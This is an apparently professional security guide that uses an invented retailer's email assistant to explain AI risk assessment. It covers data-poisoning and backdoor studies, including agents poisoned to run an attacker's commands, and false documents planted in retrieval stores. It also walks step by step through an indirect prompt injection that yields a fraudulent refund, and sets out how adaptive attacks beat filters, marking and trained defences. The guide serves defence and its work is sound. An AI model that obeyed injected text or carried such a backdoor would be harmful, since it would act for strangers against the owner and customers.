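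OWASP's list also includes the retailer's biggest problem, "excessive agency", which means giving a system more permissions, functions or independence than it needs. An owner who read only attack catalogues might overlook it because it is a weakness in the design rather than an attack.

ETSI cites all three organisations' work in its principle on threats, but its own examples would not help the retailer much. It says threat modelling should address attacks "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". These attacks all concern training data, and the retailer, which rents its model, has none of its own. The examples omit prompt injection, the retailer's main concern.

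To check for missing risks, Kressel and colleagues divide a system into four elements: the environment (such as networks and storage), the software platform, the model and the data. The retailer can ask what could go wrong in each. A stolen password belongs under the environment, and a flaw in the email software under the platform. However, the framework defines AI data as data for training and tuning, so a malicious delivery note in the customer records has no obvious place. Kressel and colleagues also advise including accidents, so the retailer should list mistaken refunds as well as fraudulent ones.

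The retailer cannot work out from a catalogue which risks to deal with first. ATLAS lists techniques that someone has carried out or demonstrated, whether or not they are common. OWASP ranks its top ten risks for language model applications in general, without considering what a particular application can access.

### Rate likelihood and impact

Many organisations score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. This is quick, but a likelihood of 4 rarely means "twice as likely as 2", so the products can mislead. Ordinary units are easier to check and to argue about:

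expected loss per year = incidents per year × cost per incident

The table applies this to four of the retailer's risks. All the figures are invented, and the second guess changes only two of the likelihoods.

| Risk | Cost per incident | First guess: incidents per year | Expected loss (rank) | Second guess: incidents per year | Expected loss (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text triggers a refund | $150 | 20 | $3,000 (4) | 100 | $15,000 (1) |
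| Injected text makes the assistant email out customer records | $200,000 | 0.05 | $10,000 (1) | 0.02 | $4,000 (4) |
| The assistant issues a mistaken refund, with no attacker | $40 | 200 | $8,000 (2) | 200 | $8,000 (2) |
| An intruder steals the assistant's account credentials | $300,000 | 0.02 | $6,000 (3) | 0.02 | $6,000 (3) |

Under the first guess, the leak of customer records is the worst risk and refund fraud the least. Under the second, they swap places. Both guesses are reasonable. The first assumes that fraudsters send 2,000 malicious emails a year, that 1% of them work, and that a leak happens once in 20 years. The second assumes that 5% of the emails work and that a leak happens once in 50 years. The leak ranks above mistaken refunds only if it happens more than once in 25 years ($8,000 ÷ $200,000 = 0.04 a year), and no retailer has the evidence to estimate its frequency that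 precisely.

Published figures do not settle the matter. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites IBM's 2025 data breach study, in which one organisation in five had suffered a breach due to shadow AI, and those with high levels of it paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. But IBM studied only organisations that had already had a breach, so the one-in-five figure is not the chance that a typical company will have a breach due to shadow AI. The extra cost may also have other causes, such as generally weak security. The retailer's assistant is also not shadow AI, because the retailer approved it.

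The retailer can still improve some of its estimates. It can measure mistaken refunds in a trial where staff check every decision, and estimate the risk of stolen credentials from its experience with other accounts. It can also test what share of injected emails succeed, but nobody can predict how many attackers will send. A fraudster who finds wording that works will probably reuse it and may share it, so refund fraud could jump from almost nothing to hundreds of cases within days, a pattern that an annual average hides.

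Ranking risks by expected loss also hides how large a single loss could be. Mistaken refunds have a higher expected loss than stolen credentials in both versions of the table, but a small retailer can absorb a $40 loss many times, while a single loss of $300,000 might close it. The owner should therefore work out the largest loss the business could survive and deal first with any risk that exceeds it, even if it seems unlikely. Harm to customers needs a separate entry because much of the damage from a leaked address falls on the customer and never appears in the retailer's accounts.

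### Choose a treatment for each risk

The owner can avoid a risk by dropping the feature, reduce it with controls, transfer part of the cost through insurance, or accept it. ETSI requires system owners to consider the cost of controls and the organisation's risk tolerance, among other factors, when choosing controls. Because the likelihoods are so uncertain, it helps to check whether a control would be worth its cost under both guesses.

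Suppose the retailer can pay $1,500 a year to restrict each search to the records of the customer whose email the assistant is answering, and that this prevents 90% of leaks. The restriction saves $9,000 a year under the first guess and $3,600 under the second. Both savings exceed the cost, so the retailer should add the restriction and doesn't need to settle which guess is right.

It is harder to decide whether to buy a filter that screens emails for injected instructions. Suppose the filter costs $6,000 a year and stops 40% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. With the search restriction already in place, it would save $1,600 a year under the first guess and $6,160 under the second. The retailer should test how often injected emails succeed before it buys anything. It should also compare the filter with limits on refunds, which would reduce losses from honest mistakes too.

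Each of these choices leaves some risk. With the search restriction, the expected loss from leaks is still $1,000 or $400 a year, partly because an attacker may forge a customer's address. The owner should record the remaining risk, who accepted it and which guesses the decision relied on, so that a later reviewer can replace those guesses with evidence. The owner should also repeat the assessment whenever the system changes. For instance, if the retailer lets the assistant change delivery addresses, an injected email could redirect a parcel, and none of the four ratings covers that risk.

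## Check models, data and suppliers

Other people made most of the retailer's email assistant. The retailer rents the model, the software around it uses open-source packages, and the mailbox connection may be a ready-made tool. An attacker who tampers with one of these parts doesn't have to break into the retailer's systems, because the retailer will install the part itself. Baselines therefore include checks for owners to make on what they buy or download. Some of these checks work well, but customers usually cannot inspect a model's training data.

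### Poisoned training data

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly copied from the public web. In fine-tuning, developers use a much smaller set of examples to teach it to answer questions, refuse harmful requests or use tools. An attacker can poison the model at either stage by planting examples in the training data. Researchers mostly study poisoning that takes effect only with a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and call the result a backdoor.

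Getting text into pretraining data can be cheap. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two methods that they found could poison ten popular datasets. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. According to NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint publication by agencies from four countries, an effective attack of this kind often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one dataset. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, which preserves the edits even if volunteers soon undo them. NSA cites an estimate that this could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

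Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random words and word fragments. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

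The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size tested with 250, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger training set gives attackers more places to plant text while the number of documents they need barely changes.

That conclusion is limited because the backdoor produced gibberish, which is disruptive but steals nothing, and may be easier to teach than more complicated behaviour. The largest model tested was also small by commercial standards, and the experiments did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

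A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, downloading and running an attacker's program, and included the later training. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The more effective trigger was text that occurs naturally on the target's own machines. With this trigger, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. A rarer trigger, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, worked on 10.5% of prompts with the largest agent.

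The two studies together do not show that 250 documents can take over an agent. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rarer trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, a result from a single training run. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model of commercial size. But attacks grew stronger with model size in the second study and no weaker in the first, so owners have no reason to assume that a bigger model is safer.

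Fine-tuning datasets are smaller and often come from fewer people. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for a success rate above 90%. When an insurer fine-tunes a model on past correspondence, its customers wrote much of the training data.

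Later training sometimes removes the backdoor. In the same experiments, clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, disabled it. A similar method made almost no difference when Hu and colleagues tried it. The results may differ because both sets of preference data concerned harmful requests. The first backdoor had changed how the model responded to those requests, while the one Hu and colleagues studied had changed which commands an agent runs.

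These results weaken NSA's suggestion to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples until the model "forgets" them. NSA made the suggestion in May 2025, five months before Souly and colleagues reported that a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data had little effect. Adding clean data may improve the model in other ways, but developers should not rely on it to protect against a backdoor.

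### False documents in the retrieval store

An attacker can also plant false facts, rather than hidden instructions, in the retrieval store. ETSI's definition of data poisoning covers only training datasets, but false facts in the store may affect a customer just as poisoned training data would. If someone adds a fake returns policy to the retailer's retrieval store, the assistant may tell customers they can get refunds two years after purchase.

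The planted text has to rank highly when the system searches for a particular question, and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, PoisonedRAG, in which five planted texts per question produced the attacker's answer 90% to 97% of the time in a store of millions of documents. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), a single planted rule reached the model on about 85% of test prompts. However, that store was so small that one rule made up 1.6% of it, and a model may ignore a rule it receives.

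Other evidence suggests that attacks on live systems are harder. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction in which the attack success rate fell as the document store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. Real systems also split documents into pieces, and users phrase the same question in many ways. *Confundo* (2026) points out that earlier experiments ignored both complications, and presents an attack designed to handle them. The 90% figures are therefore a poor forecast for the retailer, although even a low success rate could do harm if thousands of customers ask about returns.

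Filtering by content is unreliable. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that filters limited to the surface of a text check only what the attacker controls. Fact-checking also fails if every planted statement is true but the selection is one-sided.

The retailer runs the document store itself, which gives it control that it lacks over training data. It can decide who may add documents, keep customers' text separate from company policy, and have a named person approve policy changes. ETSI requires version control for AI assets and recommends being able to restore a "known good state". Once someone notices a false returns policy, the retailer can remove it in minutes without retraining the model.

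### Hostile code in models, packages and tools

A model file should contain little more than numbers, but some formats can also hold program instructions. Loading a file in Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to share models, can run whatever code its author put there. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported finding two models that exploited this on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Loading either one opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the victim's computer, and the site's scanner had not flagged them as unsafe. Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, remove this risk but do not protect against a backdoor in the model's weights.

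A software package usually runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it, so a hostile package can read that program's files and passwords. If the package is a tool for an AI agent, it also receives whatever the agent sends it. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security described postmark-mcp, an unofficial package that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark email service. Earlier versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address controlled by the package's author.

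A careful review of an early version would have found nothing wrong. Automatic updates would then have installed the hostile version without any new decision by the owner. The remedy is ordinary software practice, and ETSI requires owners and developers to follow secure supply chain processes for AI too. The retailer should have locked the tool to one version, reviewed each update before installing it, and asked Postmark whether the tool was genuine.

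### Hashes and records of origin

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, so if the buyer's hash matches the developer's, their files are almost certainly identical. ETSI requires developers to release hashes for the model components they make available. The buyer should get the hash from somewhere other than the download page, because an intruder who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too.

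Hashes work well against the expired-domain attack. If the person who compiled the dataset recorded a hash for each item, anyone who downloads it later can discard items that have changed. Hashes don't help if the material was already bad when they were recorded. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp would have passed a hash check because its author published the hostile file, and a model trained on poisoned data would pass too. NSA also recommends digital signatures, which tie a file to whoever signed it. A signature would help the retailer reject a tool that did not come from Postmark, but it can't show that an honest developer's data was clean.

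Neither measure covers pages that a developer collects directly from the web, because there is no earlier approved copy to compare them with. A customer of a hosted model has nothing to check, because it never receives the file.

Records of where data came from help when someone reports poisoned data after a model is trained. ETSI recommends recording at least the source of each item, such as a web page's address, and when the developer obtained it. Suppose researchers announce that an attacker controlled a website for two weeks in March. A developer with good records can find out within hours whether it copied the site during those weeks, something it might otherwise never learn.

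But someone has to discover the attack first, and ordinary tests may not reveal it. The poisoned documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues looked like normal technical writing. Under the standard, developers "shall" keep documentation about public training data, but only "should" make their documentation available to system owners. A developer can therefore conform without telling its customers anything about where the data came from.

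### An ingredients list for AI

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published an AI version of the software bill of materials, which is in effect an ingredients list. Its 50 elements, in seven groups, include the name, version and hash of each model, the models it came from, the origin of each dataset, the services the system sends data to, and the system's security controls. The AI list supplements the ordinary one, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) advises organisations to request when they buy any software, including AI software.

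Such a list is most useful when someone reports a problem with a component. On the day Koi Security published its findings, a company with an up-to-date list for every system could have searched for "postmark-mcp" and known which assistants to switch off, instead of asking each team. For this to work quickly, the list has to be in a format that software can search. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also warns that the list does little by itself and should feed into tools that scan for known vulnerabilities.

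The list is much less useful against poisoning, because an entry can show that a dataset came from the web but not that 250 of its documents are malicious. The working group considered adding a separate element for how much a system can do by itself, which would have helped buyers estimate the damage from a compromise. It decided against this, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety rules.

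Buyers cannot count on getting a complete list either. The G7 elements are voluntary, although the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that parallel obligations under the EU AI Act will be binding once they take effect. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the US Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that a list of optional "minimum elements" sets no minimum. They also find some elements, such as security controls, too open-ended for suppliers to fill in consistently.

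They propose starting with a smaller set of details that most producers could provide now, such as names, versions, hashes and direct suppliers. Where a supplier doesn't know something or won't disclose it, the list should record the gap as a "known unknown". This rule is sensible for the retailer's own inventory too. From an entry such as "supplier declined to disclose, June 2026", a later reviewer can see what happened, whereas a blank field might mean that nobody asked.

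### Due diligence and written justification

ETSI requires a risk assessment and due diligence for any external component, and both must cover AI-specific risks (provision 5.1.2-4). The owner or developer must also carry out due diligence on any external provider it works with, and should ensure that the provider follows the standard (5.1.2-7). Neither provision requires the provider to be certified. The standard does not specify what due diligence involves, so a questionnaire that nobody checks might pass. It would be better to ask the supplier who made the original model, who has changed it since, and what happens if someone reports a poisoned source, and to keep the answers.

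Owners and developers must also re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use (5.2.3-3). This shows whether a model performs as its maker claims, and may reveal that a copy from an unofficial source differs from the original. These evaluations are poor at finding backdoors, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general capability tests after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean one. Current AI safety audits have a related weakness, according to a University of Southampton blog post, because they focus on a model's outputs rather than its training inputs.

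An owner that chooses a model or component that is not well documented or secured must be able to justify the choice in writing, for example by explaining that no other supplier existed. It must also assess the risk, add controls to reduce it, and share the documentation with end-users in an accessible form (5.2.3-2). ETSI does not define "well-documented", but it says a developer's documentation should include the sources of training data, so a hosted model whose maker keeps those sources secret arguably fails the test. On that reading, most owners of language model systems need a written justification.

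That would be a useful exercise if the owner took it seriously. The retailer might write that no supplier with a suitable model discloses its training data, that a backdoor could therefore exist, and that the assistant therefore cannot issue a refund above $150 without approval. The approval limit matters most, because a justification that adds no control only records that the owner knew about the problem. Hu and colleagues similarly conclude that, since nobody can guarantee clean data, the more practical defence is to check and limit what an agent does.

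### What to put in a contract

A buyer who cannot inspect the training data can still ask the supplier for assurances about it. NSA recommends that buyers strongly consider requiring a formal certification that the supplier's data and models are free from "known compromised data". This is a weak assurance, because a supplier that has never checked can honestly certify that it knows of no compromised data. But in the same guidance, NSA acknowledges that filtering web-scale data is a "best-effort endeavor", so a promise that the data contains no poison would not be credible.

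More specific terms are easier to keep and to enforce:

| Ask the supplier to | What the buyer gains | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| State what it knows, does not know and will not disclose about the training data | A list of gaps for its risk assessment | Does not show that the data is clean |
| Record the source and date of web data, and search those records when someone reports a poisoned site | An answer about a specific threat | The buyer has to trust the search |
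| Explain how it filters data and provide test results | A basis for comparing suppliers | Filtering methods are still a research problem |
| Report poisoning or tampering by a fixed deadline after discovering it | Time to switch off a feature | Covers only what the supplier discovers |
| Keep a named model version available and give notice before replacing it | A chance to re-test before the change | Suppliers retire old versions eventually |

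The second term is close to a proposal by Friedman and Leiserson, who want suppliers to track their components and answer questions about them even if they don't share the full records. They acknowledge that the buyer then relies on the supplier's word. Contract law and laws against false claims can help, but only if the requirement is clear. "Maintains appropriate provenance" would be hard to enforce, whereas a court could check compliance with "Records the address and retrieval date of every web page, and will search those records within five working days of a request".

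According to Friedman and Leiserson, many makers of the largest commercial models treat training data as a trade secret, so information is missing for the models that most people use. Their commercial reason is fair, since the choice of data affects how good a model is and competitors could copy that choice if it were published. Secrecy also has a security benefit, because a complete list of sources would show attackers which expired domains to buy. A list might also expose the supplier to legal claims over text it had copied, but protecting the supplier from those claims doesn't make the buyer more secure.

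These are good reasons not to publish a full list, but much weaker reasons for refusing to say whether the data includes a specific website or to let an independent assessor examine the records in confidence. A large insurer should insist on an answer about specific websites, an independent assessment, or both before it connects a model to customer records.

The small retailer will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. It can still compare what suppliers publish, prefer one that offers fixed model versions and promises to report incidents, and write down which questions went unanswered. If an unanswered question matters for a particular feature, such as automatic refunds, the retailer can leave that feature off.

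## Defend against hostile inputs

Even if a supplier delivers sound parts, strangers can send hostile inputs to the finished system. The main danger is prompt injection for language models and evasion for classifiers such as fraud detectors. Most defences against prompt injection try to recognise or discount hostile text, and skilled attackers have beaten nearly all the ones researchers have tested properly. It is safer to design the system so that a stranger's text cannot determine its actions.

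### How an injection works

Direct injection is the simpler kind. An attacker uses the chat window on the retailer's website to send a message disguised as a new instruction from the retailer, such as a change to the discount policy. If the message is convincing, the model may respond as though the retailer had written it. The attacker sees the reply at once and can reword the message and try again.

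Indirect injection takes longer, but it can reach more. On the retailer's email assistant, it might go like this:

1. An attacker emails a complaint about a late parcel. One paragraph describes a refund as a routine step that comes before any reply.
2. The software places the email in the prompt, after the retailer's instructions.
3. The model produces a request for a refund, because in this context a refund looks like part of answering the email.
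4. The software receives a correctly formed request and passes it to the payment system with the assistant's own credentials.
5. The payment system confirms the refund, and the model writes a polite reply.

No program has malfunctioned in the usual sense, and the payment log shows an authorised account making a valid request.

David C classes this as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with fewer privileges than a program tricks it into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix this in ordinary software, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises owners to assume that an attacker who can inject text has direct access to every tool the model can use.

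### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

A parameterised query keeps a customer's text separate from the command by confining the text to a slot. As David C argued, a language model's prompt has no such separation, even if the retailer puts markers around the customer's email.

Removing dangerous characters from the email doesn't help either, because an injected instruction can consist of ordinary words. "Please refund this order" is a fair request from the person who paid for it but attempted fraud from someone else, and the wording may not reveal whether the sender is entitled to ask.

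SQL injection also shows how long a known weakness can last. David C writes that attackers had the technique in the 1990s and used it most around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It became rare only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

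### Filters, markers and training

Three common defences try to restore some of the missing separation:

- An input filter is a separate program, usually a small classifier, that reads each input and flags those that resemble an attack.
- Marking puts labels or special characters around untrusted text and tells the model to treat it as data. A variant repeats the owner's instruction after the untrusted text.
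- Training teaches the model to rank instructions, so that it follows the owner's and ignores any that appear in the data. Only a developer can do this, so a retailer that rents its model can only choose one whose maker has done it.

Filters are the easiest defense to buy and also the easiest to misjudge. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are hostile. Its filter catches 95% of the hostile inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 950 attacks and misses 50, but it also flags 9,990 honest inputs, so only 950 of its 10,940 alarms, about 9%, are real. Most of the alarms are false because honest inputs outnumber attacks 999 to 1.

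The table shows how the result changes if there are ten times as many attacks, or if attackers find wording that the filter usually misses.

| Hostile inputs per million | Share caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 900 | 9,990 | 1% |

This filter's usefulness depends on what happens after an alarm. If a security analyst spends two minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 365 hours, and someone who sees ten false alarms for every real one is likely to start dismissing them. If the filter deletes the emails it flags, nearly 10,000 honest customers get no answer. It would be better for the retailer to send flagged emails to its customer service staff, who used to answer all the mail and would now receive about 1% of it.

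The third row is the most worrying because the company would see almost no change. Alarms fall only from 10,940 to 10,090, while successful attacks rise from 50 to 900.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on how likely the case in the third row is. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted their methods to each one. The original papers on most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team objected to the usual tests, which replay a fixed list of old attacks or run a generic attack program with little computing power.

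The automated attacks ran in a loop. A language model proposed wording, a program tried it on the defended system and scored the result, and the next proposals built on that score. In one version, the researchers also retrained the attacking model during the process. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

Two of the defences mainly address jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to produce content that its developer forbids. Adaptive attacks beat both at least 96% of the time. The other ten address prompt injection:

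| Defence | Method | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Over 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% success |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injection attempts | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injection attempts | 96% success |
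| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter inputs | Over 90% success against each |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input stops a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a harmless task and compares its tool requests | 76% success, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

By contrast, on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents, the standard fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

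Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's request, so successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a step needed to complete that request. The trained models had learned to distrust instructions in the data, so attackers imitated the style of system-level instructions. Many texts that passed the filters resembled routine company procedures, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have flagged a lot of legitimate business email.

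More elaborate checks, such as MELON, did no better. MELON runs the model a second time, asking it only to summarise what its tools returned. If the model still requests the same tool actions, MELON flags the tool results as containing instructions that the model is following. Attackers who knew this wrote instructions that took effect during the user's real task but not during the summary.

On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded in every case, even with limited information about the system. The researchers also found that combining several filters did not solve the problem. An attacker can keep rewording a text until it passes two filters, even if few hostile inputs pass both at first. If each filter caught 95% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only two or three of the 1,000 hostile inputs in the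 earlier example would pass both.

These percentages measure how often attackers found wording that worked after a determined search, so they don't mean that nine out of ten hostile emails would get through to the retailer. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing power and, in the automated tests of filters, the filter's own confidence score, which a stranger sending an email would not see. The tests also differed between defences, so the table can't be used to rank them, and results from October 2025 do not carry over directly to the models on sale in late 2026.

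The study shows that a low success rate for old attacks is very weak evidence that new ones will fail. When a supplier advertises that its filter stops 99% of injections, the retailer should ask whether skilled people who knew how the filter worked have tried to beat the current version, and for how long. Even if they tried and failed, that would not prove the filter unbreakable. The testing plan should specify how many attempts make a reasonable test.

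Filters are still worth considering because many attackers are not determined. Nasr and colleagues call filters a "useful—but limited" component that can block unsophisticated attacks. In its risk assessment, the retailer guessed that a filter would stop 40% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. That guess might hold for months, then become far too high once someone shares wording that gets past the filter. The retailer can delay this by not telling senders that a filter flagged their email, since each notice helps an attacker adjust the next attempt.

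David C cites work by Microsoft in which marking data made injection harder, and notes that even simple tags around outside text can help. But marking failed more than 95% of the time against an adaptive attacker. It takes almost no effort to add, so the retailer should use it, but should not lower any risk rating because of it.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

The alternative is to accept that hostile text will sometimes control the model, and to limit what its output can trigger. David C recommends putting more effort into "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards", meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule every time. He cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach, and a later paper that describes designs for different situations.

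The retailer could apply the idea by splitting its assistant into three parts:

1. A model with no tools reads the email and fills in a short form. The form has an order number and one request type from a fixed list, such as "delivery question", "refund" or "other".
2. Ordinary code checks the form. It rejects any request type that is not on the list and any order number that does not belong to the sender's account.
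3. Ordinary code then looks up the next step in a table. A delivery question gets a standard reply with the parcel's status, while refunds and anything marked "other" go to an employee.

This is about as close as a language model system can get to a parameterised query. The email can fill a field in the form but can't add a step to the process. The assistant will not issue a refund, however persuasive the email is, because the retailer has written no code connecting the form to the payment system.

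The form makes the system less flexible. A customer might write that a lamp arrived in the wrong colour, that she is moving on Friday, and that the replacement should go to her sister unless it would take more than a week. An unrestricted assistant could check the stock, compare delivery dates and arrange everything. The form has no fields for most of these details, so the email goes to an employee.

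Suppose the free-ranging assistant can handle 800 of the retailer's 1,000 weekly emails by itself, and the form version can handle 600. At four minutes per email, the form version would leave staff with about 13 more hours of work a week. These figures are invented, but the retailer could measure the real ones in a short trial, though a trial couldn't measure the number of future attackers. The retailer could also recover some of the staff time by adding request types, as long as someone reviews the code for each one.

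A less rigid option is to reduce a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing, a rule that David C credits to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When the assistant reads a customer's email, it can do only what the customer could do on the website, such as view their own orders or ask for a return. If the prompt also contains text from somebody else, the assistant should have only the privileges that both people share. The rule depends on accurate permissions, which also limit the damage if all other defenses fail.

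Neither design protects judgements that the model itself has to make, so an injected email could still lead it to choose the wrong request type. Nasr and colleagues used a similar attack on Data Sentinel, redefining one sorting task in terms of another so that the answers kept their expected form. In the recruitment system that David C describes, the only output is the model's score for each CV. A hidden line in a CV can raise that score before the model uses any tool, and no code can check whether 8 out of 10 was fair. An employer using such a system needs someone to read the CVs, or has to accept that some candidates will cheat.

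The retailer should therefore redesign the assistant first, then mark untrusted text and choose a model trained to rank instructions. It should add a filter last, and only if a trial shows that the filter stops enough crude attacks to justify the cost.

### Evasion of classifiers

Attackers evade a fraud detector by changing the transaction data it receives, because it takes no instructions. Someone with a batch of stolen cards can make small purchases, note which ones go through, and vary the amount, time and shop until the scores stay below the alert threshold.

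Researchers have studied evasion for longer than prompt injection, mostly with images, yet Nasr and colleagues report that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break defences published at leading conferences. Programs are better than people at finding attacks on image classifiers, the reverse of what happened with language models. A classifier trained on a fixed set of altered examples quickly fails against new ones. Only training that repeatedly searches for the most damaging alterations has produced meaningful resistance, and only to the kinds of alteration included in the search.

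Sotiropoulos applies this to a software company that runs a fraud detector. The company reassesses the risk of evasion whenever it changes a detection threshold or the model's features. It stress-tests the new settings and monitors incoming transactions for suspicious patterns. When the supplier of its base model releases a version with more training against evasion, the company adopts it. These steps are sensible, but the guide does not estimate how much fraud any of them would prevent.

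The company also has an advantage over defenders of image classifiers, because a thief still has to get the money out. The thief can easily change the hour of a purchase but will struggle to obtain a receiving account with five years of honest history. A detector that relies more on facts that are hard to fake will be harder to evade, even if it scores slightly worse on past data.

### What the guidance asks for

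ETSI names indirect prompt injection in the introduction to the European standard but not in its provisions. The closest provision is 5.1.2-2, which requires developers and system owners to ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack covers any specially crafted input that makes a model produce unintended outcomes, so the provision applies to prompt injection.

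Nobody who runs a language model on text from strangers could promise to meet this requirement literally, though. ETSI concedes in provision 5.1.3-4 that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite the controls. An assessor therefore has to decide how much failure "withstand" allows, and the standard gives no measure for this.

Provision 5.2.1-4.1 is more concrete but fits the problem badly. It requires "checks and sanitisation" of data and inputs when the model is designed and again when it is revised. ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating inputs to remove malicious content, among other things. That works for a date field, but removing malicious content from a customer's email would require a reliable detector, which nobody has built.

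In the joint agent guidance, ASD recommends defending against prompt injection by validating all inputs to an agent, using prompt injection filters, and setting a clear hierarchy of instructions in the prompt. It also says agents should consider how far they can trust each source of data. ASD says strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks, so it advises several overlapping layers, with controls wherever information enters or leaves the system.

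The same guidance recommends a design-based measure, defining "explicit control flows" that keep an agent's planning within authorised actions. The retailer's form is one example. But ASD lists this among dozens of recommended practices without indicating that it is likely to be more reliable than a filter. A busy team could install a filter, write a hierarchy into the system prompt and believe it had done most of the work. ASD also suggests having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first carries them out, but an attacker may be able to deceive both if the second agent reads the same hostile text.

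In the UK implementation guide's chatbot example, Sotiropoulos recommends validating input and sanitising users' prompts to reduce the risk of injection. If the chatbot summarises documents, its developer should warn the system owner about indirect injection so that the owner can add measures such as checks on PDF files. Sotiropoulos also asks designers to link each standard control to test cases that show whether it works.

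Sotiropoulos rates indirect injection as high for a recruitment chatbot but low for one that summarises internal documents. The low rating is risky to copy because internal files often contain text from outside, such as suppliers' quotes or customers' complaints. The contrast would be reasonable if employees wrote every document. An owner should base the rating on who wrote the text and what the system can do after reading it.

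GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, comes closest to providing a checklist. Its register for AI agents lists 46 numbered risks, with controls for each. For risk 34, prompt injection through malicious websites, the controls include fetching web results through a structured search service instead of copying whole pages, adding input guardrails that detect injection, and prioritising results from verified sites.

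### General or specific wording

There is a good case for a baseline that sets a duty to "withstand" attacks without prescribing methods, because that duty will still make sense when today's filters are obsolete. Early developers tried to control models with short commands in the prompt, and attackers soon learned to cancel them with opposite commands. If a standards body had made that technique compulsory, companies would still have to show assessors a defence that no longer worked. An attacker can change wording in an afternoon, whereas ETSI's approval procedure alone took three months.

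The argument against such a duty is that nobody can check whether a company has met it. One company might run an old filter in front of an assistant that can issue refunds, while another has made it impossible for emails to trigger payments. Both could claim to have designed their systems to withstand adversarial attacks, so the claim would not help a customer compare them.

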